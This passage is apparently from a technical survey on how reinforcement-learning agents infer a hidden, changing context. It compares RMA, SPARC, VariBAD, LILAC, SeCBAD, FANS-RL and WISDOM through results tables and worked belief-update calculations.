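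On the robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and uses the latest estimate from the encoder, which runs only 10 times a second. Kumar and colleagues also tried the simpler design, a policy that takes the whole history directly as input. It walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, and the robot's small computer could run it only 10 times a second.

### Why the encoder trains on its own imperfect runs

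The obvious way to collect training data for the encoder is to record the policy walking with the true latent, but the robot walks well in every such recording. In deployment, some of the encoder's estimates will be wrong, so the policy will act for the wrong conditions and the robot may stumble. If it does, the history will contain a stumble, which was absent from the training data, and the encoder's next estimate may be even worse.

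Kumar and colleagues instead ran the policy on the encoder's own estimates, starting with an untrained encoder. The early runs went badly, but the simulator still provided the true latent at every step, so each stumble gave a labelled example of how, say, low friction appears when the robot is already off balance. For 1,000 rounds, they alternated between collecting such runs and training the encoder on them.

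The same problem arises when adaptation works well. Son, Shkurti and colleagues (2026), in *TAM*, used a context encoder to correct a robot arm's motor torques without changing its control policy. With these corrections, the arm followed its intended path more closely than it had in the training data, so its histories differed from those the encoder was trained on. They therefore tested a version trained further on simulated runs with the corrections active.

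### RMA against its alternatives

Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with several alternatives in simulation, using slightly wider parameter ranges than in training (payloads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg, for example). Each figure is an average over three separately trained policies, each tested for 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Information about the context | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
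| Robust policy | none | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Explicit parameter estimation | estimates of the 17 physical numbers | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Search for the latent | 40,000 steps of trial and error | 41.7% | 0.95 m |
| RMA without its encoder | none | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| RMA | latent estimated from 0.5 s of history | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Expert | true latent | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

RMA came within three percentage points of the policy that received the true latent. Without its encoder, it did ten points worse than the robust policy. Losing context information can therefore make a policy that has learned to rely on it worse than one that never had any.

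Explicit parameter estimation, also called system identification, is the older approach. *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017) combined a "universal policy", which takes the physical parameters as input, with a network that predicts those parameters from recent states and actions. In Kumar and colleagues' test, this method covered slightly more distance than the robust policy but succeeded less often. They concluded that estimating every parameter is difficult and unnecessary. One likely reason is that the training objective penalises errors in parameters that barely affect the gait as well as errors in those that matter.

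Online system identification does better on some tasks than on others. Son and colleagues found that, on a real robot arm, it raised the number of successful box pushes from 10 to 12 out of 21 but lowered the success rate at flipping a cube from 50% to 34%. When balancing a ball on a plate, it reached 13.1 goals in 15 seconds, almost as many as the 13.6 their own method reached.

### Windows that contain a change

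Kumar and colleagues redrew the context at random within each episode, with a probability $\rho$ per step of 0.01 in the test and 0.004 in training. Regimes therefore lasted 100 steps on average in the test, or one second, and 250 steps in training. A 50-step window has 49 boundaries between consecutive steps, and the probability that at least one of them is a change point is

$$1 - (1-\rho)^{49} \approx \begin{cases} 0.39 & \text{for } \rho = 0.01 \text{ (test)} \\ 0.18 & \text{for } \rho = 0.004 \text{ (training)}. \end{cases}$$

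In the test, then, about two windows in five mixed evidence from different regimes.

The effect on the estimate depends on how the encoder weighs old and new steps. Suppose it averaged a reading from each of the 50 steps. If someone put a 6 kg load on the robot, the estimate would be 1.2 kg after 10 steps and 3 kg after 25, which is too low but moves in the right direction from the start. If a motor's wiring reversed, from $+1$ to $-1$, the average would keep the wrong sign for 25 steps, and the policy would push the wrong way for a quarter of a second. RMA's encoder is a convolutional network, which can learn to give recent steps more weight. Training encourages this because the correct answer is always the current latent, and 18% of the training windows contained a change.

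A shorter window clears out old evidence sooner, but leaves fewer readings with which to average out noise. A simple model shows how the two effects balance. Suppose each step gives an independent reading of the context with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, each redraw picks a fresh context from a distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and the encoder averages the last $K$ readings. If few windows contain more than one change, the mean squared error is roughly

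$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{2}{3}\,\rho\,\tau^2 K.$$

The first term is noise, which falls as the window grows. The second comes from outdated readings, which become more common as the window grows. The error is smallest at

$$K^* = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{3}{2\rho}}.$$

If the context changes four times as often, the best window is half as long. At RMA's test rate, a 50-step window would be best if the noise in one reading were about four times the spread of the contexts. A trained encoder can do better than a plain average, so the formula shows only how the best length varies with noise and the rate of change.

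RMA's small deficit against the expert suggests that delayed estimates did little harm in this test. The contexts probably overlapped a lot, since a robust policy with no context information succeeded 62% of the time, so an outdated estimate would seldom lead to the opposite of the right action. The results are also averaged over all moments, so they don't show how badly the robot walked just after a change.

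In one trial, the real A1 robot walked onto an oily plastic sheet with plastic covering its feet. When it began to slip, the estimated latent changed, and it stayed at its new level while the surface remained slippery. The robot regained roughly its old rhythm, with higher torques. RMA succeeded in 90% of the runs over the oil. In another trial, someone threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back mid-run. Its body dipped and then recovered, and the latent again moved to a new level.

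The model above ignores brief disturbances, such as a bump, which should not alter the estimate for long. In *ε-WM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a method with a single timescale, whether a window length or a step size, must either react to every bump or keep outdated dynamics for too long. Their model predicts a robot's motion and uses its own prediction errors to make two corrections. The fast correction halves about every three steps unless new errors renew it, while the slow one accumulates errors and doesn't decay. A bump therefore mainly affects the fast correction, while a new payload affects both. In simulation, the model's errors when predicting several steps ahead were 16% to 34% lower than those of the strongest alternative. These results measure prediction accuracy and don't show whether a policy's return would improve.

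### Searching for the latent on the robot

An encoder isn't the only way to choose the latent. Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, trained a four-legged robot to copy the movements of a dog. Their policy also took a compressed description of the simulated physics as input. On the real robot, they found a suitable latent by trial and error:

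1. Draw a latent $z$ from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Run the policy with that latent for one trial and record the return.
3. Shift the distribution toward the latents that earned more than average.
4. Repeat, and finally use the centre of the distribution.

This took about 50 trials of 5 to 10 seconds, or roughly 4 to 8 minutes of movement for each skill. Unlike inference, search doesn't need the history to reveal the context. It also doesn't require the real robot to match any simulated one, since it keeps whichever latent works best. However, the robot has to act with poor latents during the search, and the context has to stay the same until the search ends.

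The second requirement explains the 41.7% in the RMA comparison. The search used 40,000 control steps, which is 400 seconds at 100 steps per second. If the context kept changing at the test rate, it changed about 400 times during the search. No single latent could suit all those contexts, so the result is weak evidence of how search performs when a robot has one fixed, unfamiliar body.

In that setting, Peng and colleagues found that adapted policies outperformed robust ones on most skills on the real robot. Robust policies were sufficient for simple skills such as stepping in place, but the robot tended to fall when it used them for faster skills such as pacing and spinning. In simulations with unfamiliar physics, the adapted pacing policy scored above 0.6 out of 1 in 50% of environments, compared with 38% for the robust policy.

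Peng and colleagues also studied how strongly a policy should depend on its latent. They added a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the information that the latent carries about the physics. With a very large $\beta$, the latent carries no such information and the policy becomes a robust one. With a $\beta$ near zero, the policy can depend on fine details of the simulated physics that no real robot reproduces. Policies trained with a larger $\beta$ did better before the search but improved less during it. A $\beta$ of $10^{-4}$ gave a good balance.

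### Learning the context by predicting motion

RMA needs a simulator that reports the true context, but an encoder can also learn without these labels if its output has to help predict what happens next. A network needs some representation of a body's mass to predict how much the body will accelerate under a given torque.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an encoder, called CaDM. It turns the last $K$ state changes and actions into a latent $z_t$. One network, $f$, then uses the latent to predict each next state, and another, $b$, uses it to predict each previous state. Training minimises

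$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=t}^{t+M-1} \Big[ \log f(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, z_t) + \beta \log b(s_i \mid s_{i+1}, a_i, z_t) \Big],$$

where $\beta$ now sets the weight of the backward predictions. The same latent has to serve for $M$ steps into the future, so encoding the details of a single moment doesn't help much. Predicting backwards is meant to keep the latent from fitting only the forward dynamics of the training environments.

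Agents can plan with the forward model or pass the latent to an ordinary policy. One test of the second approach used HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, with body masses somewhat outside the training range. A policy without context information averaged a return of 808, and one with CaDM's latent averaged 1,224, though both figures varied widely between runs. Appending the raw history to the input instead reduced the return to 361. On a pendulum task, raw history helped, but CaDM's latent helped more. On cartpole, neither made a noticeable difference because the policy without context already scored 199 out of 200.

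The training objective relies on the context staying the same over the $K$ past steps and the $M$ future ones. Lee and colleagues drew a new context only at the start of each episode, so this could fail only across the break between episodes. If the context changed partway through the $M$ steps, the encoder would have to predict the new context from past steps that contain no information about it.

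*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar encoder, DALI, to DreamerV3. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. It already has a recurrent memory, but the memory's fixed number of units must hold the context, the current motion and the noise. A separate encoder can use its units mainly for the context.

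Their theorem gives the window length that such an encoder needs. To capture all but a fraction $\delta$ of the information about the context, a window on the order of

$$K \sim \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

steps is sufficient, where $\lambda$ measures how quickly distant moments become statistically independent. For $\delta = 0.01$ and a typical $\lambda$ of 0.1, Röder and colleagues give a window of about 64 steps, compared with episodes of 1,000. The theorem assumes that the context is fixed for the episode, that small changes in context have small effects, and that the policy explores enough for different contexts to produce different motion. It concerns the information in the latent and doesn't guarantee a higher return.

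### Keeping only what the policy needs

An encoder trained to predict the next state has to represent everything that affects that state, including details that never change the best action. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) instead trained the encoder with the policy's own learning signal. RMA's first phase similarly uses reinforcement learning to determine what the 8 numbers contain, but it does so using the true context.

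On four tasks, Ndir and colleagues compared their joint method with an encoder trained on prediction. They scaled the scores so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained only in the default context gets 1. In contexts between the training values, the joint method scored 1.01 on Pendulum, against 0.47 for the predictive encoder, and 1.04 against 0.93 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The two methods scored nearly the same on CartPole.

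On MountainCar, where a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the joint method lost by 0.32 to 0.58. The context was engine power, which ranged from −5 to 5 in training, and negative values reverse the controls. Benad and colleagues had similar trouble on tasks with reversed actions when the policy's learning signal altered their hypernetwork. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that joint training is risky when contexts demand opposite actions.

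Another possible cause is that the encoder's inputs differed between training and testing. In training, it received 20 transitions drawn from all past experience in the same context. In testing, it received only transitions from the current episode, which at first all came from near the starting point. RMA avoids this kind of mismatch by training on its own runs.

The encoder also averages over every transition since the episode began. If the context changed at step 500, half of the transitions in the average at step 1,000 would still come from the old context. The method therefore suits contexts that last a whole episode, the only kind Ndir and colleagues tested.

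### SPARC: training both phases at once

With RMA's two phases, engineers have to choose one version of the first-phase policy before training the encoder, and a poor choice affects everything that follows. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) combines the phases. Its method, SPARC, trains two policies at the same time: an expert that receives the true context and an adapter that receives the last 50 observations and actions. After each round of reinforcement learning on the expert, the adapter's encoder takes a training step toward matching the expert's current latent, which keeps changing as the expert learns, and the adapter copies the expert's remaining layers. The adapter chooses the actions during training, so its encoder still learns from the adapter's own imperfect runs.

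The main test used the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. Grooten and colleagues trained on about 400 cars and tested on the roughly 100 most unusual ones, including a racing kart and a pickup truck. The table gives the percentage of these unfamiliar cars that finished a lap. Its last column, from an extended version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), compares results before and after a March 2025 game update that slightly altered the physics.

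| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross | Grand Valley, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 | 93.2 → 74.8 |
| Observation and raw history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 94.2 → 72.8 |
| RMA | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 | 95.2 → 81.6 |
| SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 | 98.1 → 97.1 |
| True context, no history | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 93.2 → 91.3 |

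The physics update gives the clearest result: SPARC lost one percentage point, RMA lost almost 14, and the policy with raw history lost 21. The true context described only the car, not the new physics, but the car's recent motion reflected both. Grooten and colleagues believe SPARC outperforms RMA because its encoder trains against many versions of the expert instead of one.

SPARC's advantage is smaller elsewhere. On Catalunya Rallycross, the shortest track, the two policies without a context encoder drove slightly faster laps than SPARC. In simulated robot tasks with unfamiliar winds, SPARC averaged 10,018 on HalfCheetah, compared with 9,034 for RMA and 5,725 for a policy given only the current observation. On the two-legged Walker2d, it scored 2,528 against 2,496 for the observation-only policy, a difference well within the margin of error. On the one-legged Hopper, it scored slightly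 below the policy given raw history.

The extended version also compared training with the expert driving and training with the adapter driving. At the Nürburgring, 85.4% of the unfamiliar cars finished when the expert had driven during training, compared with 89.0% when the adapter had. Completion didn't differ on the other two tracks, so training on imperfect runs helped only modestly. In unfamiliar winds, a history of 50 steps gave a better average return than shorter or longer ones. The wind and the car stayed the same throughout each episode, so the longer histories contained no outdated evidence, and this test doesn't show which length would be best if the context changed midway.

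### Contexts far from the training range

An encoder learns to recognise conditions from examples, and the policy that uses its output also learns from examples. Both can work in contexts slightly outside the training range, and sometimes well outside it. For example, the A1 robot carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it was trained with loads of only up to 6 kg.

Other methods deteriorated quickly outside their training range. Röder and colleagues tested DALI on a task in which the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Within the training range of gravity and string length, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1. Outside it, where gravity fell to a tenth of Earth's or rose to twice Earth's, the best version of DALI scored 0.37. That was well above DreamerV3 with domain randomisation (0.20) and above two agents that received the true context (0.23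 and 0.28), but DALI still failed on most attempts. With a planner that used CaDM's model, HalfCheetah's return fell from 8,264 in the training range to 7,087 just outside it and 4,662 farther out. Ndir and colleagues' agent did no better than a random one on pendulums much shorter or longer than those in training.

Poor estimates are probably not the only cause, since agents with the true context also did badly in the ball-and-cup task. Their policies had never trained in such conditions.

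### Contexts that recent motion does not reveal

The encoder can't infer a context that hasn't affected the history it receives. For example, it can't infer the friction under a robot's feet from a history in which the robot only stood still.

*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) reports a milder form of this problem on a life-sized two-legged robot. The encoder's error stayed high throughout training, probably because the robot's joint and body sensors didn't fully reveal the latent. The policy had trained with exact latents, so its performance dropped significantly when it received the encoder's estimates instead. To remedy this, a third phase kept the encoder fixed and used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy while it ran on the imperfect estimates.

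A robot arm's recent movements may also contain little information about the arm's own properties, because it may hold an almost constant position for several seconds or push an object whose resistance hides those properties. Son and colleagues therefore gave their encoder a 12-second window, so that it could still use earlier movement without contact. After a change, however, some outdated evidence remains in the window for 12 seconds. In their box-pushing test on a real arm, their method succeeded in 16 of 21 trials, a policy with RMA in 11, and a policy with no adaptation in 10.

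A policy that infers changes from its recent movements sometimes detects them too late to respond. The A1 had no camera, so it could detect a step only after a foot had missed the ground. It walked down a set of stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had not been trained on stairs. Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes fell when the ground dropped suddenly or rocks blocked several of its legs, and they recommend adding vision.

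A policy may be unable to infer from its recent movements that the goal has moved. The encoders in RMA, CaDM, DALI, SPARC and the method of Ndir and colleagues take states or observations and actions as input, but not rewards. If only the reward changes and the physics stays the same, the history they receive contains no evidence of the change.

RMA's encoder also outputs 8 numbers whether or not the last half-second of movement was informative. It gives no measure of their uncertainty, so the policy has no direct signal of when to act cautiously.

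## How should an agent's belief about the context change when the world does?

An agent can keep a probability for each possible context and update those probabilities after each step. If the context can change, each update must also shift some probability to contexts the environment may have just entered. Without this shift, the agent becomes slower to notice a change the longer the old context has lasted, but if the shift is too large, the agent mistakes noise for change. RMA's encoder gives only a single estimate of the latent, whereas most of the methods below also represent how uncertain the estimate is. These methods differ mainly in the pattern of change they assume.

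### Acting on a belief

Let $b_t(c)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to context $c$ after $t$ steps. This distribution is the agent's belief. When the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receives reward $r_{t+1}$ and arrives in state $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(c) = \frac{p(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c)\; b_t(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c')\; b_t(c')}.$$

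If a slip is four times as likely on ice as on concrete, one slip multiplies the odds of ice by four.

The policy takes the belief as an input, so the pair $(s_t, b_t)$ serves as the state. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting problem a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Each action changes both the agent's state and its belief. The best policy for this problem, the Bayes-optimal policy, gathers information only as far as doing so raises the total reward in the remaining time.

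The example of the robot with two gaits shows when gathering information is worthwhile. Striding earns 10 on concrete and 0 on ice, while shuffling earns 4 and 7. Suppose the two surfaces are equally likely, the surface never changes, and the robot can't tell from either gait which surface it is on. Shuffling is then the better gait, with an average of 5.5 per episode against 5 for striding. The robot could also spend one episode testing the ground, which earns nothing but reveals the surface. It would then choose the right gait and average 8.5 per episode. Over $N$ episodes, testing first earns an average of $8.5(N-1)$ and shuffling throughout earns $5.5N$, so testing earns more if there are at least three episodes (17 against 16.5 for three).

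Information loses value when the context can change. If the surface switches with probability 0.2 between episodes, the robot that tests first earns only 13.6 over three episodes, and it would do better to shuffle from the start.

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is infeasible except in tiny problems, because the agent would have to plan over every belief it might hold. A common shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one context from its belief and acts as if it were true until the next draw. Zintgraf and colleagues compare the two approaches on a small grid with a hidden goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the cells where the goal could be in an efficient sweep. An agent using posterior sampling picks one possible cell, walks straight to it, then picks another, and often revisits cells along the way. The goal stayed in place over six episodes of 15 steps. From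 the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent did as well as an agent that already knew where the goal was, while posterior sampling took until the sixth.

### Learning the update by meta-training

Meta-training trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. Three well-known methods use meta-training to replace the exact belief calculation with a neural network.

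RL² is the simplest method. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network that receives observations, actions, rewards and a signal marking the end of an episode. The network's internal memory holds what it has learned about the current task, without an explicit belief. PEARL uses a separate encoder to turn recent transitions into a probability distribution over latents, and gives the policy a sample from it.

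VariBAD comes closest to the Bayes-adaptive formula. Its recurrent encoder $q$ reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the latent $z$. The policy receives both, so it can behave differently when the standard deviation is large. During training, a decoder $p$ uses the latent to predict every state and reward in the trajectory up to the final step $H$, including those still to come. Training maximises

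$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H} \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(z \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

VariBAD's training objective has two terms. The first favours latents that explain the whole trajectory, and the second penalises beliefs that move away from the previous one without good reason, by measuring the difference between the two distributions. At deployment, VariBAD runs without the decoder and its weights stay fixed. In a gridworld with a hidden goal, it matched the fully informed agent from the third episode.

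Training for all three methods usually keeps the context fixed while the agent gathers evidence. Zintgraf and colleagues define the belief over transition and reward functions that are constant for a given task. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, list a hidden context that stays fixed within each episode as a standard feature of meta-reinforcement learning.

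VariBAD's training objective depends on this assumption because one latent has to explain the entire trajectory. If an episode contains $n$ regimes of similar length, only about $1/n$ of the steps the decoder has to predict belong to the current regime. In *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) suspected that the encoder would learn an average of the contexts. They tested VariBAD on the simulated robot Ant with a target direction that changed during the episode, and lengthened the episodes from 100 to 500 steps while keeping the average regime length the same. VariBAD's reward per step fell as the number of regimes grew.

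### Twenty observations for one regime, then a change

A calculation with two regimes, A and B, shows how much the assumption matters. Each observation points to the true regime with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2, so it favours the regime it points to by 4 to 1. The agent starts at even odds and sees 20 observations in a row that point to A.

If the agent assumes that the regime never changes, its odds depend only on the totals:

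$$\frac{b(A)}{b(B)} = 4^{\,n_A - n_B},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the observations for each regime. After 20 observations for A, the odds are about a trillion to one. If the regime now switches to B, the agent needs 20 contrary observations just to get back to even odds. In practice it takes longer, because one observation in five still points to A. The balance shifts by only 0.6 observations per step on average, so the agent needs about 33 steps.

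Now suppose the agent assumes that the regime switches with probability $\rho$ at each step. Before it applies Bayes' rule, it mixes the two probabilities:

$$\bar b(B) = (1-\rho)\, b(B) + \rho\, b(A).$$

This step keeps the probability of B above $\rho$ however long regime A has lasted, provided $\rho$ is below one half. The table shows the probability of B after the same 20 observations for A, followed by a run of observations for B.

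| Contrary observations in a row | $\rho$ = 0.1% | $\rho$ = 1% | $\rho$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 56% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% | 82% |
| 3 | 10% | 51% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 81% | 92% |
| 5 | 63% | 94% | 92% |

With an assumed rate of 1%, the belief is about even after three contrary observations and clearly favours B after four. Some observations after the switch still point to A, so the agent takes four or five steps on average to favour B, instead of 33.

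A high assumed rate causes false alarms. Suppose the regime never leaves A and one observation in five points to B by chance. An agent that assumes a 1% rate wrongly favours B on a little over 1% of steps, mostly after three misleading observations in a row. An agent that assumes a 20% rate favours B after every misleading observation, so it is wrong on 20% of steps. Only the latest observation determines which regime it favours. If B means that the motor is wired backwards, each false alarm sends the cart the wrong way.

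The assumed rate matters less when each observation carries more information. If an observation favours the true regime $L$ to 1, the number of contrary observations needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\log(1/\rho)}{\log L}.$$

Underestimating $\rho$ by a factor of ten therefore adds about 1.7 observations when $L = 4$, but only half an observation when $L = 100$.

If regime A later returns, the two-regime agent can handle the change because it already knows how A and B behave. An agent that faces many possible contexts has to make stronger assumptions about how one context follows another.

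### Contexts that an agent can forecast

LILAC, the agent that Xie and colleagues designed, assumes that the context stays fixed during an episode and then moves by a rule that the agent can learn. It works as follows:

1. Before each episode, a recurrent network forecasts the latent from those of earlier episodes.
2. The policy acts on this forecast for the whole episode.
3. After the episode, an encoder infers the latent from what happened, and a decoder uses it to predict the episode's transitions and rewards.
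4. Training improves these predictions and the policy. It also favours latents that follow a sequence the recurrent network can forecast.

LILAC can prepare for the next context before seeing any evidence of it, whereas VariBAD must start each new task from a general prior.

In the experiments, the context followed a smooth cycle. A robot arm had to reach an unseen target that moved 0.5 radians around a circle after each episode. HalfCheetah had to match a target speed that rose and fell as a sine wave, and in one test the wind varied too. The mass of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, also followed a sine wave. LILAC achieved higher and steadier returns than soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses stored experience. SAC had no context input here and settled on an average behaviour. LILAC also outperformed an agent that inferred a latent within each episode but didn't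 model changes between episodes. Each result came from three training runs.

Xie and colleagues then moved the target by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians per episode and found that LILAC's performance hardly depended on the speed. This is not very surprising, because a target that always moves 0.8 radians is as predictable as one that always moves 0.2. A target that jumped to a random place each episode would be a harder test, since its past positions would not help predict the next one. LILAC keeps its forecast until the episode ends, even if the first few steps contradict it. Xie and colleagues suggest combining the forecast with evidence from the current episode.

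### Stable regimes of random length

Many changes happen partway through an episode and follow no cycle. Chen and colleagues give the example of a video call, where network capacity stays roughly constant for a while and then jumps. Their method, SeCBAD, assumes that each context lasts for a random number of steps, after which the environment draws a new one independently of the old. Under this assumption the agent can't predict the new context, so it has to detect the change and discard the evidence from before it.

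SeCBAD therefore estimates how long the current regime has lasted. Let $g_t$ be the number of steps since it began. At each step, either the regime continues and $g_t = g_{t-1} + 1$, or a new one begins and $g_t = 1$. For every possible length $i$, SeCBAD computes

$$p(g_t = i, \tau_{1:t}) \propto \sum_k p(g_{t-1} = k, \tau_{1:t-1})\; p(g_t = i \mid g_{t-1} = k)\; p(s_t, r_{t-1} \mid \tau_{t-i:t-1}).$$

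The middle factor is the assumed switching rate. The last factor measures how well the evidence since the supposed start of the regime predicts the newest state and reward. If the robot hit ice three steps ago, a latent inferred from the steps on ice predicts the next slip much better than one inferred from the last hundred steps, so the probability that the regime began recently rises.

The full belief is a weighted average over all possible lengths:

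$$b_t(c) = \sum_i p(g_t = i \mid \tau_{1:t})\; q(c \mid \tau_{t-i:t}).$$

In deployment, SeCBAD uses only the most likely length, which worked about as well in tests as sampling one. During training, it also receives noisy readings of the context from the simulator, which make the boundaries between regimes easier to find.

Chen and colleagues tested SeCBAD on five tasks in which the target direction, speed or position changed during the episode. Its learning curves ended above those of VariBAD and a recurrent policy. The gap was small where a single step revealed the context, as when HalfCheetah had to run forward or backward, and large where the context took several steps to infer, as when Ant had to run in a changing direction. In one recorded episode, the other agents soon stayed near one spot, while the SeCBAD agent kept turning toward the new target. It missed one change there, but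 this did little harm because the new direction was almost the same as the old one. On the video-call task, SeCBAD performed almost as well as an agent that received the hidden network conditions.

They also checked what happens when the assumed switching rate is inaccurate. A constant rate of 1 in 80 performed almost as well as a rate estimated from simulated regimes, and the inferred lengths were only slightly less certain, because the evidence outweighed the prior. This fits the two-regime calculation for large $L$, but it is a mild test because 1 in 80 was probably close to the true rate. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which followed the same set-up, drew regime lengths with a mean of 60 steps.

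The independence assumption is a drawback when regimes recur. SeCBAD begins each new regime from the same general prior, so the tenth rush hour is no easier to recognise than the first. An agent that learned how contexts follow one another could use that pattern.

### Several factors that change separately

A single latent has to represent every change. If the wind shifts while the goal stays the same, the encoder may alter the part of the latent that describes the goal. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced FANS-RL, which keeps separate latents for changes in the dynamics and the reward. Each latent evolves as a Markov process, so its next value depends only on its current value and random noise.

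FANS-RL first collects experience and learns which state variables, actions and latent factors affect one another. It then drops every variable that has no direct or indirect influence on reward. The pattern of connections stays fixed after that, while the agent continues to infer the latent factors and train its policy. Feng and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, enough data determines the connections among states, actions and rewards, and which state variables are affected by changes in the latent factors. It does not fully determine how the latent factors influence one another.

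The table gives average final returns over ten runs, where higher is better. The informed agent received the hidden conditions.

| Task and change | SAC | LILAC | VariBAD | FANS-RL | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, wind between episodes | −113.4 | −70.1 | −75.5 | −32.6 | −24.4 |
| HalfCheetah, wind within episodes | −107.5 | −72.9 | −65.1 | −54.0 | −48.2 |
| HalfCheetah, continuous wind | −112.0 | −58.4 | not tested | −24.8 | −12.3 |
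| HalfCheetah, wind and target speed | −105.3 | −45.6 | −38.6 | −36.2 | −15.2 |
| Minitaur, mass within episodes | −9.6 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 44.9 |
| Minitaur, mass and target speed | −8.7 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 40.2 | 43.0 |

Apart from the informed agent, FANS-RL had the highest return in every row. LILAC and VariBAD, which assume that the context stays fixed within an episode, had much lower returns than FANS-RL when the wind changed every 10 steps or the mass every 20. When Feng and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, performance dropped most without the factored structure.

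The tests that combined two changes give weaker support for separating the factors. On HalfCheetah, where wind and target speed both varied, FANS-RL beat VariBAD by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. It did much better than VariBAD in the combined Minitaur test. But in both tests the two quantities followed the same sine wave, so a single number could have described them both. The tests therefore don't show how well FANS-RL handles factors that change independently.

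FANS-RL also assumes that the times of abrupt changes are known. In the tests with changes inside an episode, the changes always came at the same steps, and the algorithm revised its latents only at those steps. It therefore did not have to detect changes, which is the problem SeCBAD addresses. Chen and colleagues' experiments do not compare the two methods directly either, because the baseline they label FANS-RL is a version of VariBAD that predicts only the current step.

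The learned connections also limit which changes an agent can adapt to. Feng and colleagues expect an agent that saw only changes in gravity while learning these connections to perform poorly when the wind changes, because it has no latent connected to the right variables.

### Irregular change on several timescales

LILAC's test environments repeat at a constant pace, but many real cycles speed up and slow down. Wang and colleagues designed their method, WISDOM, for contexts that change at irregular intervals during an episode. They illustrate the problem with a noisy signal that oscillates faster and faster. Three stretches of the signal have different frequencies but almost the same mean and variance, so those two statistics can't distinguish them.

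WISDOM treats the sequence of inferred latents as such a signal and applies a wavelet transform, which separates slow trends from rapid variation. In its simplest form, the Haar wavelet, the transform takes the values in pairs and computes

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad g = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The sums $u$ contain the trend and the differences $g$ contain the detail. For the latents 1, 1, 1, 5, the differences are 0 and −2.8, so the jump shows up the first time the transform is applied. For 1, 1, 5, 5, both differences are 0 because the jump falls between the pairs. Applying the transform again to the sums, 1.4 and 7.1, gives a difference of −4, which reveals the jump. Each repetition covers a timescale twice as long.

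In WISDOM, a network learns the weights used in these sums and differences, then converts the results back into a sequence of latents for the policy. During training, the network learns to predict later latents from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy improves on its predecessor, but the proof assumes perfect optimisation, so the case for WISDOM rests on experiments.

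The main experiment used eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, in which the target position changed during the episode. The table gives success rates in per cent over six training runs.

| Method | How it models change | Door-Unlock | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no model and no memory | 1.7 | 65.8 |
| RL² | no explicit model, recurrent network | 5.8 | 63.7 |
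| PEARL | context stays fixed | 10.3 | 65.8 |
| SeCBAD | stable regimes of random length | 11.6 | 68.5 |
| CEMRL | contexts fall into clusters | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| TRIO | latents follow a Gaussian process | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| COREP | causal graph separates stable from changing parts | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| WISDOM | trends on several timescales | 91.6 | 97.2 |

Success rates vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. SAC cannot detect a change, yet it succeeded in 100% of trials at closing a door and 98% at closing a faucet. For those tasks the target positions are evidently overlapping contexts, so one way of moving the arm works for all of them. The differences between methods are much clearer when the task is unlocking a door.

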